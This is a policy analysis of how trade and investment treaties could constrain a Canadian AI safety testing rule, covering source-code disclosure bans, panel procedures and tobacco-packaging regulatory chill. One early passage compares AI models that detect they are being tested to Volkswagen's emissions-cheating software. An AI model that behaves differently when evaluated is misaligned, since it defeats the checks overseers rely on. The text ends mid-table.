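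The claim about documented harm overstates the text, which permits inspections and examinations without requiring an accident first. The point about grounds for an investigation is stronger, because a regulator that may look only where it already has a reason will miss problems that leave no outward sign. The point about audits also holds, at least where the law makes access to code compulsory.

How much the source-code rules reduce safety depends on what officials can learn without the code. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without seeing any source code, and American regulators then confronted the company. By then, the cars had been passing their official tests for years. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being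 tested too, and AI regulators have no obvious equivalent of a road test. Access to a model's weights would help more with this problem than access to its source code, and the treaties probably do not restrict access to weights.

Industry groups defend the rule. CCIA (2025), an association of computer and communications companies, told the US Trade Representative that the USMCA's digital commitments had proved durable and flexible enough for governments to adjust their laws. It added that other countries had copied many of them, including the limits on forced source-code disclosure, into agreements without the United States. The App Association (2025), which represents app developers, asked ASEAN for a ban on forced disclosure that covered algorithms and applied to both market entry and "conducting business in-country". That ban would be wider than the USMCA's, and without an exception it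 could block a disclosure demand made long after a product's release.

The extent to which governments have copied the source-code ban only partly supports CCIA's position. Mahusin and Prilliadi note that DEPA, the upgraded trade agreement between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand, and the WTO's draft text on electronic commerce all lack a binding rule on source code. Governments that did copy the ban often widened its exceptions, which suggests that they found the early versions too restrictive. Mahusin and Prilliadi would keep the ban but add express rights of access before and after release, and clear protection for voluntary disclosure and public procurement. That text would be better for an AI regulator than the USMCA's or the CPTPP's.

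The companies' case is stronger for AI than for most software because of the risk of theft, which has little to do with trade. A government office that holds a copy of a powerful model's code or weights gives criminals and foreign intelligence services another place to steal them from. A safety regulator should worry about that as much as the developer does. Inspecting the code or weights on the developer's own secure machines would reduce the risk and make it easier for Canada to show that it had the safeguards the exception requires.

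### Washington's change of position

The United States was the main promoter of source-code rules until 2023. In WTO talks on electronic commerce among about 90 members, it had proposed a ban modelled on the USMCA's. On 25 October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for that proposal, and for others on data flows and the location of computers. The US Trade Representative's office said it wanted to leave room for debate because many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code. Critics of the large technology companies, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, welcomed the decision. Business groups objected, as did Senator Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the committee responsible for trade. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 had no source-code rule.

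The withdrawal did not change the USMCA, so Article 19.16 still bound all three countries and an American complaint against Canada would have been as legally valid as before. It would have been embarrassing, though, because Canada could have cited the US government's own reasons for withdrawing.

The second Trump administration has gone back to seeking such promises from individual countries. The tariff deal it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 barred demands for source code as a condition of doing business. Public Citizen and CCIA sent their comments for the USMCA's joint review that autumn. The United States declined in July 2026 to extend the agreement, so the three governments are due to review it every year until it expires in 2036, and any of them could propose new wording for Article 19.16.

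Canada may also get a chance to accept a looser rule in a digital trade agreement with the EU. Talks have begun, after preliminary discussions that started in February 2026, according to RegFollower. The EU will presumably want the same exception it obtained from Singapore. Canadian officials could then demand a French developer's code before release, if Canadian law gave them the power, but the USMCA would still stop them from routinely demanding an American developer's code.

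## What a panel could decide

Most of the duties in these agreements are harder to enforce than the source-code rule, where a single breach is enough to bring a case before a panel. To enforce a duty against Canada, a foreign government needs the duty to be binding, a forum for its complaint, and a penalty large enough to matter to Canada.

### Which duties a government can enforce

Article 28.20 of the USMCA, in the text that Global Affairs Canada publishes, lets a government bring a case over good regulatory practices only against "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction". In 2018, the International Economic Law and Policy Blog quoted a version that said "sustained and recurring". The change to "or" helps complainants a little, because a sustained failure is now enough even if it does not recur.

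Chapter 28 does not define "sustained" or "recurring", but a footnote in the USMCA's labour chapter does. There, "sustained" means consistent or ongoing, "recurring" means repeated in a related way, and an isolated instance does not count. A panel interpreted the same words in 2017, in a case the United States brought under an earlier trade agreement with Central America, accusing Guatemala of failing to enforce its labour laws. The panel looked for repeated behaviour of a similar kind, or prolonged and consistent behaviour. The United States proved failures at eight workplaces but lost, largely because it could not show that they had affected trade. Chapter 28 does not require an effect on trade, but a panel would probably still require a pattern of conduct.

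If Canada skipped the comment period only for the example rule, that would be an isolated instance. The United States would need several such cases, though they could concern different subjects because the duty is about procedure. A complaint might therefore combine an AI rule with rules on pesticides and packaging. A series of emergency AI regulations, each issued without a draft, could also amount to a pattern.

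Chapter 28 also requires Canada to maintain certain systems, such as a single website for draft rules and a procedure for reviewing old ones. If Canada abolished one of these, the failure would be continuous, so the United States would not have to wait for a second instance. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020) states that the chapter required no change to Canadian law. Canada is therefore most likely to breach the chapter by dropping something it already does.

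No government has brought a case under Chapter 28. In May 2026, the Trade Agreements Secretariat's *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes* listed five completed cases between governments. Two concerned Canada's dairy quotas, and the others concerned American solar tariffs, rules of origin for cars, and Mexico's corn decree. USTR's *Chapter 31 Disputes* also lists American complaints about Mexican energy policy and Canada's digital services tax, neither of which reached a panel.

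Under the CPTPP, Article 25.11 rules out dispute settlement for the whole chapter on regulatory coherence.

The rules on products are binding, but the USMCA and the CPTPP limit where a government can enforce them. Both agreements incorporate the main articles of the TBT Agreement. Article 11.3 of the USMCA and Article 8.4 of the CPTPP then bar cases that rest "exclusively" on those articles, so a government with only that kind of claim has to go to the WTO. Because of the word "exclusively", a complaint that also alleges a breach of the agreement's own additions, such as the CPTPP's six-month interval, can probably include claims under the incorporated articles.

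| Duty | Wording | Where a government can complain | What the winner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a draft rule and its evidence (USMCA 28.9) | "shall", under normal circumstances | USMCA panel, if the failure is sustained or recurring | Suspend trade benefits |
| Allow 60 days for comments (USMCA 28.9) | "should normally" | No binding duty to enforce | Nothing |
| Publish views on the comments (USMCA 28.12) | "shall" | USMCA panel, if the failure is sustained or recurring | Suspend trade benefits |
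| Carry out impact assessments (USMCA 28.11) | "should encourage" | No binding duty to enforce | Nothing |
| Cooperate with foreign regulators (USMCA 28.17) | "should encourage" | No binding duty to enforce | Nothing |
| Good regulatory practices (CPTPP Chapter 25) | Mostly "should" | Questions in committee only | Nothing |
| Non-discrimination, necessity and international standards for products (TBT 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4) | "shall" | WTO panel; a USMCA or CPTPP panel only alongside another claim | Retaliate with the WTO's permission, or suspend benefits under the trade agreement |
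| Explain why a rule departs from an international standard (USMCA 11.5) | "shall", on request | USMCA panel | Suspend trade benefits |
| Leave source code alone (USMCA 19.16) | "shall" | USMCA panel, after a single breach | Suspend trade benefits |

Chapter 31, as published by Global Affairs Canada, lets a government challenge a "proposed" measure as well as one in force. If the example rule's draft appeared on 9 January 2027, the United States could request consultations that day and a panel on 25 March, more than three months before the final rule. It could challenge the draft over source code or discrimination, but not under Chapter 28, because a claim under that chapter requires a pattern and a single draft does not establish one.

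Under Chapter 31, a country can also complain about a lawful measure that destroys a benefit it could reasonably have expected. The benefit can arise under the chapters on goods and services but not under those on digital trade or good regulatory practices. Such complaints rarely succeed, and the United States would have to show that nobody could have foreseen AI safety rules.

### Discrimination

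Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. WTO judges ask whether a rule harms the competitive position of imports and, if so, whether that harm comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States lost on the second question in the clove cigarettes case.

The non-discrimination test matters more for AI than the other product tests because it has equivalents for online services. The USMCA's chapters on services and digital trade both contain non-discrimination articles, including one on digital products. Canada therefore could not avoid the question of discrimination by showing that an AI model is not a good.

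The example rule would fall mostly on American companies, which would harm their competitive position if Canadian rivals were exempt. Canada would answer that the threshold follows a model's capability, and that American companies build most of the highly capable models. The strength of that answer would depend on how Canada chose the threshold. If it chose 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, the figure in California's SB 53, it could say that it had copied an American law. If it chose 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and its largest domestic developer had just trained a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it would need a technical reason for that number.

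Exemptions are risky for the same reason. An exemption for small companies is probably defensible, since they have fewer staff to run tests, but one for companies that do their research in Canada would be very hard to defend.

### The necessity test, step by step

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not meeting it. The Appellate Body explained how to apply this rule in a 2012 case about American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna.

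Judges first consider the rule's objective. Article 2.2 lists several legitimate objectives, including national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deceptive practices. A rule against AI-assisted attacks easily fits the first two.

Panels then examine how much the rule contributes to its objective. It need not achieve the objective completely, and there is no minimum contribution. They also consider how much the rule restricts trade, and how likely and serious the harm would be without it. A catastrophic danger counts in the regulator's favour, even if its probability is uncertain.

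In most cases, the panel's last step is to compare the rule with alternatives that the complaining government proposes. The rule fails this comparison only if that government shows that an alternative restricts trade less, contributes at least as much to the rule's objective, and is reasonably available to the regulating country.

Suppose the full example rule removes 40 percent of the danger and costs foreign developers $200 million a year. (Panels look at lost trade, for which cost to foreign suppliers is only a rough guide.) A voluntary code that cost $50 million would not defeat the rule, because it would remove only 10 percent of the danger. Now suppose Canada could accept test reports that developers had already prepared for California or the EU, which might cost $80 million and still remove 40 percent. Canada would then struggle to explain why it insisted on separate tests.

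Duplicate testing is the example rule's weakest point under this test. Canada could fix it by accepting equivalent foreign reports and requiring extra tests only for dangers those reports don't cover. The USMCA adds a related duty for goods in Article 11.6, as published by Global Affairs Canada. A government that requires an outside body to test a product may not insist that the body be located in its territory, though it may reserve the testing for its own agencies. A Canadian rule sending all AI medical devices to a private laboratory in Montreal would breach that article.

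The other weak point is the rule's contribution to its goal, since officials cannot yet show how much pre-release testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe. This weakness is limited because judges accept reasoned qualitative evidence, and the complaining government would have the same difficulty proving that its alternative worked as well.

Governments have generally passed the necessity test. In 2011, panels found that American tuna labels and American rules requiring meat labels to state the country of origin failed it, but the Appellate Body reversed both findings in 2012. The American ban on clove cigarettes and Australia's law on plain tobacco packaging also passed. The United States lost the tuna, meat and clove cases on discrimination instead. A Canadian drafter with limited time should therefore check the threshold and the exemptions before considering whether the rule is strictly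 necessary.

Article 2.2 would apply fully to the example rule only if Canada added a pass mark for AI inside products.

### International standards

Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, including standards about to be completed, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach its objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the standards and pursues a listed aim such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although a complaining government can rebut the presumption.

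In the leading case, the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to carry it with a qualifier such as "Pacific". Peru, which exports a different species, challenged the EU rule and won in 2002. The Appellate Body held that a rule that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. But it also held that the complaining country must prove the standard would be effective and appropriate, which favours the regulator.

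It would be hard to find an international standard adequate for AI safety rules. ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for industrial and electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular risk reviews. Companion standards from 2025 cover impact assessments and the qualifications of auditors. A company could meet all of these standards without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. At the start of 2026, ISO and IEC were still drafting parts of a series on AI testing, including one on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Europe's standards for the AI Act were also late, which was one reason the Commission gave for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

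Canada could therefore truthfully argue that the published management standards would be ineffective for its purpose. That defence would weaken if ISO and IEC finished a good testing standard. Because of the "imminent" wording, officials would have to check that standard's progress while drafting their rule. A sensible rule would refer to the standard for test methods and let the department add tests for new dangers.

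The USMCA goes further than the WTO text. When deciding whether a standard is international, governments may not consider where the standards body is based or whether it is private. The test is a set of principles adopted by the TBT Committee, such as openness and consensus. An American organisation open to everyone can therefore write an international standard. A group of leading developers that admits members only by invitation would probably not qualify, because in the tuna case the Appellate Body refused to recognise a body that new countries could join only by invitation.

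If no suitable international standard exists, Article 11.5 requires Canada to consider standards from bodies in any of the three countries. These could include work by NIST, the US standards agency, which published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Canada may reject a standard that someone proposes in time, but must explain its reasons in writing wherever practicable. If the rule departs from a relevant international standard, Canada must identify the scientific or technical evidence for the departure when the United States asks.

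Article 11.4 could matter if Canada prefers the European approach. It bars a government from favouring standards developed through a process that treats people from the three countries worse than people from the standards body's own territory. European standards bodies work through national members, and American companies usually take part through European subsidiaries. If Canada accepted only European standards for AI in medical devices, the United States would have a plausible complaint. Canada would avoid that complaint by accepting other standards as well.

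### Exceptions for health and security

A government that breaches a duty may still have a defence. Article 32.1 of the USMCA (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023) applies the WTO's general exceptions to particular chapters. For goods, including the chapter on technical barriers, a government may defend measures necessary to protect human life or health. For services and digital trade, it may also rely on public order, or on enforcing otherwise lawful rules about matters such as safety and fraud. The measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or be a disguised trade restriction.

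These defences also compare the measure with alternatives, but here the regulating government has to prove that its measure is necessary. The requirement for every developer to deposit its source code before release would probably fail. The United States would suggest inspecting code on the developer's own machines when test results gave cause for concern, and Canada would have to explain why that was not enough. A demand to see one dangerous model's code would be much more likely to succeed.

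Chapter 28 is not on either list, so Canada could not use health as a defence for repeatedly skipping public comment. It would have to rely on the chapter's own allowance for urgent problems. The investment chapter is not on either list, so its ban on forced technology transfer has no general health defence.

Under another provision, Article 32.7, the agreement does not require disclosure that would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. Canada could therefore withhold a developer's confidential test report from the evidence it publishes with a draft rule, without having to call the report a security matter.

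The security exception in Article 32.2 covers the whole agreement, including Chapter 28, and lets a government apply measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The WTO's older exception for goods uses similar words but, as Policy Magazine's *Updating Canada's Trade Laws to Meet (Legitimate) National Security Threats* points out, applies only in defined circumstances. These include trade in arms and emergencies in international relations. WTO panels have held that they can check whether those circumstances exist, and in 2022 they rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs.

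The USMCA has no such list of circumstances, so a panel could probably review only whether Canada was acting in good faith, if it could review the rule at all. A duty to test whether AI models help users make biological weapons or attack power grids would easily qualify. A duty to report ordinary fraud or biased hiring decisions would not look like a security measure. If Canada wanted to rely on this exception, it should separate the two kinds of duty in the rule, because one weak claim could make a panel doubt the rest.

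Canada has long objected to American claims that Canadian steel threatens US security. If Canada invoked the exception broadly for chatbots, that objection would be harder to sustain. The CPTPP has nearly identical exceptions (World Trade Institute, *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)*, 2016).

### How long a USMCA case takes

The governments must consult for 75 days before one of them can request a panel, and appointing it takes about a month. The whole process lasts about 330 days, including the panel's two reports and the time allowed for a settlement. The treaty allows the panel an extra 30 days in exceptional cases.

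The five completed cases took between seven and sixteen months from panel request to final report, and the corn case took the longest. Including consultations and the settlement period, the United States would have had to wait about twenty months in that case before it could retaliate. If the United States requested consultations on the example rule in August 2027, it could retaliate in late June 2028 on the treaty's timetable, or in about April 2029 at the pace of the corn case. Canada could keep the rule in force until then, and by 2029 the models that led to the dispute would probably be obsolete.

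Canada could not stop the case by refusing to take part. A panel exists as soon as the complaining government delivers its request, and if the other government will not help choose the members, they are chosen without it. In four of the five cases, the governments agreed to three members instead of five. Neither government can appeal the panel's decision.

### What the loser must do

A panel normally decides only whether a government has broken its obligations. It makes recommendations if both sides ask for them, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that these do not bind the governments, which can negotiate their own terms. Canada might amend the rule, or keep it and offer compensation such as lower tariffs on other goods.

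If the two sides cannot agree, the winner should first suspend trade benefits in the same sector, but may turn to other sectors if that is impracticable or ineffective. Canada sells the United States far more cars and lumber than AI, so Washington would probably target those goods. Washington would not need the panel to approve the amount beforehand. If Canada thought the amount manifestly excessive, it could ask the panel to reconvene, and the panel would normally answer within 90 days of reconvening.

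The penalty for a purely procedural breach would be small. If Canada had given companies no chance to comment on several rules, the United States would have to estimate how much trade it had lost as a result, which might be close to nothing. Canada could also fix the breach by republishing the rules and taking comments. But a code-deposit requirement that kept American models off the Canadian market would cause a large, measurable loss.

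Even so, former US trade officials do not expect governments to comply automatically. One wrote for Brookings that governments comply where it is politically achievable. After losing the first dairy case, Canada rewrote its quota rules but still left out retailers and restaurant suppliers. The United States brought a second case and lost it in November 2023. The United States also lost the case about the origin of cars in January 2023 and had not changed its position by the end of 2025. A Canadian government that lost a case on AI might likewise rewrite one clause and wait to see whether the United States brought another.

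### Appealing into the void

A government that loses a WTO dispute can appeal, but the Appellate Body has too few members to hear a case. According to *Target Mexico*, in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' magazine The Monitor, the first Trump administration refused to approve new members in order to force reform of the dispute system, and the Biden administration continued the policy.

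Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without adoption the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking legal effect by filing an appeal that never ends. The United States did this with the 2022 steel rulings. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen panel reports were stuck in such appeals.

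Canada, the EU, China, Japan and others agreed from 2020 onwards to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. If China challenged a Canadian AI rule at the WTO, Canada could therefore receive a final ruling against it. The United States has not joined, so Canada could block an American victory by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Doing so would be embarrassing because Canada helped set up the arbitration system, but its rule would survive.

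The United States would therefore have good reason to prefer a USMCA panel. To get one on product rules, it would have to add a claim under the USMCA's own text, such as that Canada failed to explain why it rejected an American standard. Once a government requests a panel in one forum, it cannot take the same matter to another.

Before 2019, the WTO route was slow but could be effective. Canada and Mexico began their case over American meat labels in December 2008. Seven years later, in December 2015, they won permission to retaliate with tariffs on about $1 billion of trade a year, and Congress repealed the labeling requirement for beef and pork the same month. The case is the clearest example of smaller countries forcing the United States to drop a product rule.

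Few disputes over product rules reach a ruling. Lachmann counts 57 WTO disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, 11 of which led to rulings under it. Governments had raised all 11 as trade concerns in the TBT Committee, ten of them before the dispute began. Canada would almost certainly hear American objections there long before the United States brought a case. Governments have raised concerns more often since the Appellate Body stopped working.

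### When a company can sue

All the cases so far are between governments. Article 31.21 of the USMCA forbids each member country from allowing lawsuits in its own courts against another member for breaking the agreement. An American developer could not, for example, ask a court in California to rule that Canada's testing requirement violates Chapter 28.

Companies can separately bring claims against governments through investor-state arbitration, but American companies can no longer do so against Canada. NAFTA allowed such claims, and a transitional right to bring them over older investments ended in mid-2023. Thomas (2021), in *Dispute Resolution under USMCA*, criticises the first Trump administration for insisting on this change, which he says severely weakened the mechanism.

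The CPTPP still has investor-state arbitration, and Canada accepts it. A Japanese developer with a subsidiary in Toronto could bring a claim, and since September 2026 a British one probably could too. An American company might try to bring one by holding its Canadian business through a British subsidiary. Canada could block the claim if the subsidiary did no substantial business in Britain, but several American developers have large British offices.

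To bring a claim, the company would need an investment in Canada, such as an office or a data centre. Selling access to a model from London would not be enough. The company also could not base a claim on the CPTPP's rules about consultation and impact assessment. It would have to argue that Canada had discriminated against it, treated it with gross unfairness or in effect expropriated its business. The treaty protects non-discriminatory rules made for public welfare from most expropriation claims, so the example rule should be fairly safe. A sudden ban on a model that the company had built its Canadian business around would be riskier.

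If the company won, the arbitrators would award it money but could not order Canada to repeal the rule. A government facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars might reconsider its rule anyway. The CPTPP's negotiators addressed that worry for tobacco. Article 29.5 lets a government block any investor's claim against its tobacco-control measures, even after the case has begun, but gives it no such power over claims against AI rules.

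## Tobacco packaging: delay caused by the threat of a lawsuit

A government may drop, weaken or postpone a rule because it fears a trade or investment dispute, even if the claim against it would fail. Scholars call this regulatory chill. The best-documented example is plain packaging for cigarettes, which replaces logos and brand colours with a drab standard pack carrying health warnings and the brand name in ordinary type. Tobacco companies fought the idea for a quarter of a century, and some governments delayed adopting it while they watched the fight.

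### Canada's abandoned plan

Canada could have been the first country to require plain cigarette packs. In February 1994 the federal government lowered cigarette taxes to undercut smugglers. Cheaper cigarettes were likely to attract more young smokers, so the health minister, Diane Marleau, asked the House of Commons health committee to study plain packaging.

Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds gave the committee a legal opinion by Carla Hills, who had negotiated NAFTA as US Trade Representative and since returned to private practice. Hills argued that plain packs would breach NAFTA and amount to expropriation because they would prevent the companies from using their trademarks, and that Canada would therefore owe the companies hundreds of millions of dollars. NAFTA was only a few months old, no company had yet sued a government under it, and nobody could tell the committee how arbitrators would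 rule.

The committee nevertheless recommended in June 1994 that the government prepare legislation while it waited for research. An expert panel reported in March 1995 that plain packs would probably discourage some young people from starting to smoke. The government then dropped the plan, and no company filed a claim.

Health campaigners have blamed the NAFTA threat for the delay, but there are other good explanations. On 21 September 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down most of the federal ban on tobacco advertising as an unjustified limit on free expression. Ministers then had to rebuild their existing tobacco law, and plain packaging would have faced the same constitutional objection. The industry had also warned of job losses in Quebec, which was about to vote on independence. The timing slightly supports these explanations, because a government that had given in to Hills's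 opinion would have had no reason to continue the research for another nine months. But the court ruling does not explain why plain packs were missing from the new tobacco law that Parliament passed in 1997.

Another Canadian example is just as ambiguous. In 1998 Canada lifted its ban on trade in MMT, a petrol additive, and paid the American manufacturer, Ethyl, US$13 million to end a NAFTA claim. Critics of investor-state arbitration often cite the case. Rao (2023), in *Large Corporations and Investor-State Arbitration*, points to evidence that Canada lifted the ban because it had lost a separate case before a domestic trade panel. But the payment suggests the NAFTA claim also had some effect.

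Canada passed a law allowing plain packaging in 2018, and manufacturers had to use plain packs from November 2019, 25 years after the committee's report. The NAFTA threat may account for some of that delay, but how much is unknown.

### Three cases against Australia

Australia's prime minister and health minister announced a plain-packaging law on 29 April 2010, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd (HK) v Commonwealth of Australia* (2016). Parliament passed it in November 2011 with support from both main parties. Plain packs reached the shops in December 2012, five months later than planned, and the government blamed the slip on delay in the Senate.

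British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco and Philip Morris first challenged the law in Australia's highest court, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Legal cases initiated by tobacco industry*. They relied on the constitution's requirement that the federal government acquire property only on fair terms. In August 2012 the High Court rejected the challenge by six votes to one. The majority held that the government had restricted the companies' trademarks but had not acquired any property.

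Philip Morris also brought an investor claim. In February 2011, ten months after the announcement, it moved ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong company, because Australia and Hong Kong had an investment treaty that allowed such claims. The Hong Kong company filed its claim on 21 November 2011. On 17 December 2015 the arbitrators unanimously ruled that they could not hear it, so they never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award Regarding Costs*, they found an abuse of rights because the company had reorganised when a dispute was already reasonably foreseeable, and mainly to gain the treaty's protection.

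Meanwhile, Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia had complained to the WTO, beginning in March 2012. Tobacco companies helped some of these governments with their legal costs. Ukraine later dropped out, and in June 2018 a panel rejected the other four complaints, finding that plain packaging helped to reduce smoking and passed the necessity test. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed. The Appellate Body's remaining members, who had stayed on to finish the case after the body stopped taking new ones, rejected the appeals in June 2020. The WTO proceedings took more than eight years, and plain packs were on sale for most of that time.

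Australia won all three cases but still paid for them. Sydney Business Insights' *a half-burnt cigarette* puts the external cost of the investor case at almost A$24 million, of which Philip Morris had to repay only half. The government kept the amount secret until 2019, when a freedom-of-information request forced its release. An earlier release had shown invoices of A$38,984,942.97, which SEATCA's *Revealed* (2018) reported as the cost of fighting Philip Morris. The government later said the total covered all three proceedings.

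### Uruguay's near retreat

In 2008 and 2009, Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single version, so a company could no longer sell "red" and "blue" packs of the same brand, and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris filed a claim under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay in February 2010, a few days before President José Mujica took office.

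In July 2010 Mujica's government said it would reduce the warnings to 65 percent. It changed its mind after protests at home and offers of help from abroad, including money for lawyers from the charitable foundation of Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York. Sydney Business Insights argues that Uruguay could not have defended the case without that money.

The arbitrators upheld both measures in July 2016, though one of the three dissented on the single-version rule. The majority held that Uruguay had made a reasonable public-health rule in good faith and owed no compensation. Uruguay could rely on evidence that countries had gathered under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and did not need to produce its own studies. Philip Morris had asked for about US$22 million. Uruguay spent about US$10 million on its defence and recovered US$7 million. It kept its rules throughout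 the case and later adopted plain packaging.

The outcome is encouraging for AI regulators, but part of it would be hard to repeat because no treaty recommends specific safety tests for AI models the way the tobacco convention and its guidelines recommend large warnings. If a developer challenged the example rule, Canada would have to rely more on its own evidence.

### Countries that waited and countries that went ahead

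New Zealand announced in February 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, quote its government as acknowledging that it would "need to manage some legal risks" after the challenges in Australia. A parliamentary committee backed the bill in August 2014, but the government then delayed it for almost two years. Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after Australia's victory over Philip Morris.

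The investor's case against Australia delayed New Zealand's rule but not Australia's, even though no tobacco company had sued New Zealand. New Zealand had earlier cited the WTO case as a reason for delay too, but it did not wait for that ruling, perhaps because an investor can win money and a government complaining at the WTO cannot. By 2016 New Zealand could also point to several other countries with similar laws.

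Berge and Berger cite research that found similar hesitation over tobacco packaging in Guatemala, Honduras, Chile, Namibia, Gabon, Togo and Norway. *Threats and allegations*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, describes how the industry sent governments legal warnings by letter and in consultations, and paid other organisations to repeat them.

Ireland and the United Kingdom passed plain-packaging laws in March 2015, before the arbitrators had ruled on either of Philip Morris's claims, and France followed in January 2016. Britain's stated reason for pausing its plan in July 2013 was to wait for evidence from Australia on whether the packs worked. A British court upheld the UK law in May 2016. Large companies could sue these governments too, but mostly in domestic and European courts, whose law the governments' officials knew well.

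| Country | Plan | Law or rule adopted | In force | Delay due to investment or trade threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Study in 1994 | 2018 | November 2019 | Unknown; a court ruling is a strong rival explanation |
| Australia | April 2010 | November 2011 | December 2012 | None visible |
| Uruguay (large warnings, single version) | 2008 | 2008–09 | 2009–10 | None in the end; the government nearly weakened the warnings |
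| New Zealand | February 2013 | September 2016 | March 2018 | About two years, and at most three and a half |
| Ireland | 2013 | March 2015 | September 2017 | None visible |
| United Kingdom | Consultation in 2012 | March 2015 | May 2016 | None clear; a nine-month pause, officially to study evidence |

The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) treated Philip Morris's two defeats as refuting the chill argument. The defeats did reassure other governments, and more than twenty countries have now adopted plain packaging. But New Zealand's two-year wait was already over when the post appeared. A company that expects to lose can still gain several years of sales in neighbouring markets, which may be worth far more than its legal fees.

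### Counting rules that governments changed

Political scientists and lawyers have tried to find out whether tobacco is typical. It is easiest to count how often governments change a rule after an investor has sued over it. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2019), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined 809 public cases filed between 1987 and 2017 and found 370 in which the investor disputed an identifiable regulation. In 87 of these (23.5 percent), the government later changed the regulation in the investor's favour, although arbitrators can only award money. Governments made such changes to 20 of the 99 regulations they had successfully defended.

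The 23.5 percent figure probably overstates chill. The study has no comparison group of similar, undisputed rules, and governments often amend old rules. One Argentine emergency law accounts for 25 of the cases, and the study treats a law's expiry as a change. If all 25 are among the 87, leaving them out lowers the share to 18 percent.

Rao used a larger set of 1,178 cases, including disputes over contracts and seized property, and found that governments repealed or amended the disputed measure in 80 of them, or 6.8 percent. The rate was 11.7 percent for investors with at least 250 employees and 5.8 percent for smaller firms. Large firms were no more likely to win in arbitration. Rao's case studies suggest that they get measures changed more often because they combine the claim with lobbying, domestic lawsuits and pressure from their home governments. Most leading AI developers are large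 by this definition and can use all of those methods.

Neither study covers rules that governments never adopted. Berge and Berger tried to detect these by comparing 855 cases against 112 countries with the environmental rules those countries passed between 1990 and 2017. They found no overall chill. Countries with highly capable bureaucracies, a group that includes Canada, did pass fewer rules while cases against them were pending, perhaps because their lawyers checked new proposals more carefully. Countries with weak bureaucracies passed more. This may be partly because governments that regulate a lot also attract more claims, which would hide some chill in the overall figures.

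The closest test of the tobacco case is a study by Moehlecke, summarised in Poli Sci Data's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*. Governments were slower to adopt two kinds of anti-smoking rule that companies had challenged in arbitration, but no slower to adopt other anti-smoking rules. Chill of this kind is narrow, because a successful threat against one policy doesn't deter a government from regulating the industry in other ways.

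Maffett, Milone and Rao (2025), in *The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations*, looked at share prices instead. When a foreign investor challenged a regulation that applied to a whole industry, other firms in that industry rose in value. So did domestic firms that could not easily bring such claims, so shareholders probably expected lighter regulation, not damages. The effect appeared mainly in developed countries. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may overestimate how easily such challenges deter governments. Garcia Sanchez (2023), in *Defrosting Regulatory Chill*, reached the opposite conclusion about energy policy after analysing 25 years of disputes.

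It is difficult to count the rules that governments drop or weaken because of a threatened lawsuit, since ministers rarely have to explain why they dropped a plan. Legal advice is usually confidential, as are many company letters threatening to sue. A rule weakened before publication looks the same in the records as one that officials always meant to be mild. Governments rarely admit openly that a threat influenced them, but Indonesia did after mining companies threatened claims over its ban on open-pit mining in protected forests. Its forestry minister said that "investors demand compensation and Indonesia cannot pay", and the country then reclassified some of the forests so that mining could continue.

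### When waiting makes sense

Berge and Berger suggest that some regulatory chill may be sound risk management, since a government that might owe a large sum has good reason to wait for a test case. Whether this applies to the example rule depends on how much harm the delay would do.

Suppose a developer threatens Canada with a $1 billion claim, Canada has a 5 percent chance of losing, and its defence would cost $15 million. The expected cost of the claim is then $65 million. Suppose also that the rule would cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by 1 in 1,000, a benefit worth $500 million a year. Each year of delay would therefore lose $300 million in net benefits, and a delay of three and a half years, the longest estimate for New Zealand, would lose about $1.05 billion. On these numbers, Canada should go ahead with the rule.

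A finance ministry might still advise waiting, because the government would have to pay any award out of its own budget, while no minister gets credit for an accident that doesn't happen. If Canada's chance of losing rose to 50 percent, or the claim to $20 billion, the calculation would become much closer or reverse. Delay also does more harm in AI than in tobacco, because cigarettes changed little between 2013 and 2016, whereas several generations of AI models come out in three years.

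### Which AI developers could sue Canada

In 2023, American developers lost the ability to bring claims directly against Canada, but companies from several other countries can still do so if they have an investment there.

| Developer's home | Possible route against Canada | Position |
|---|---|---|
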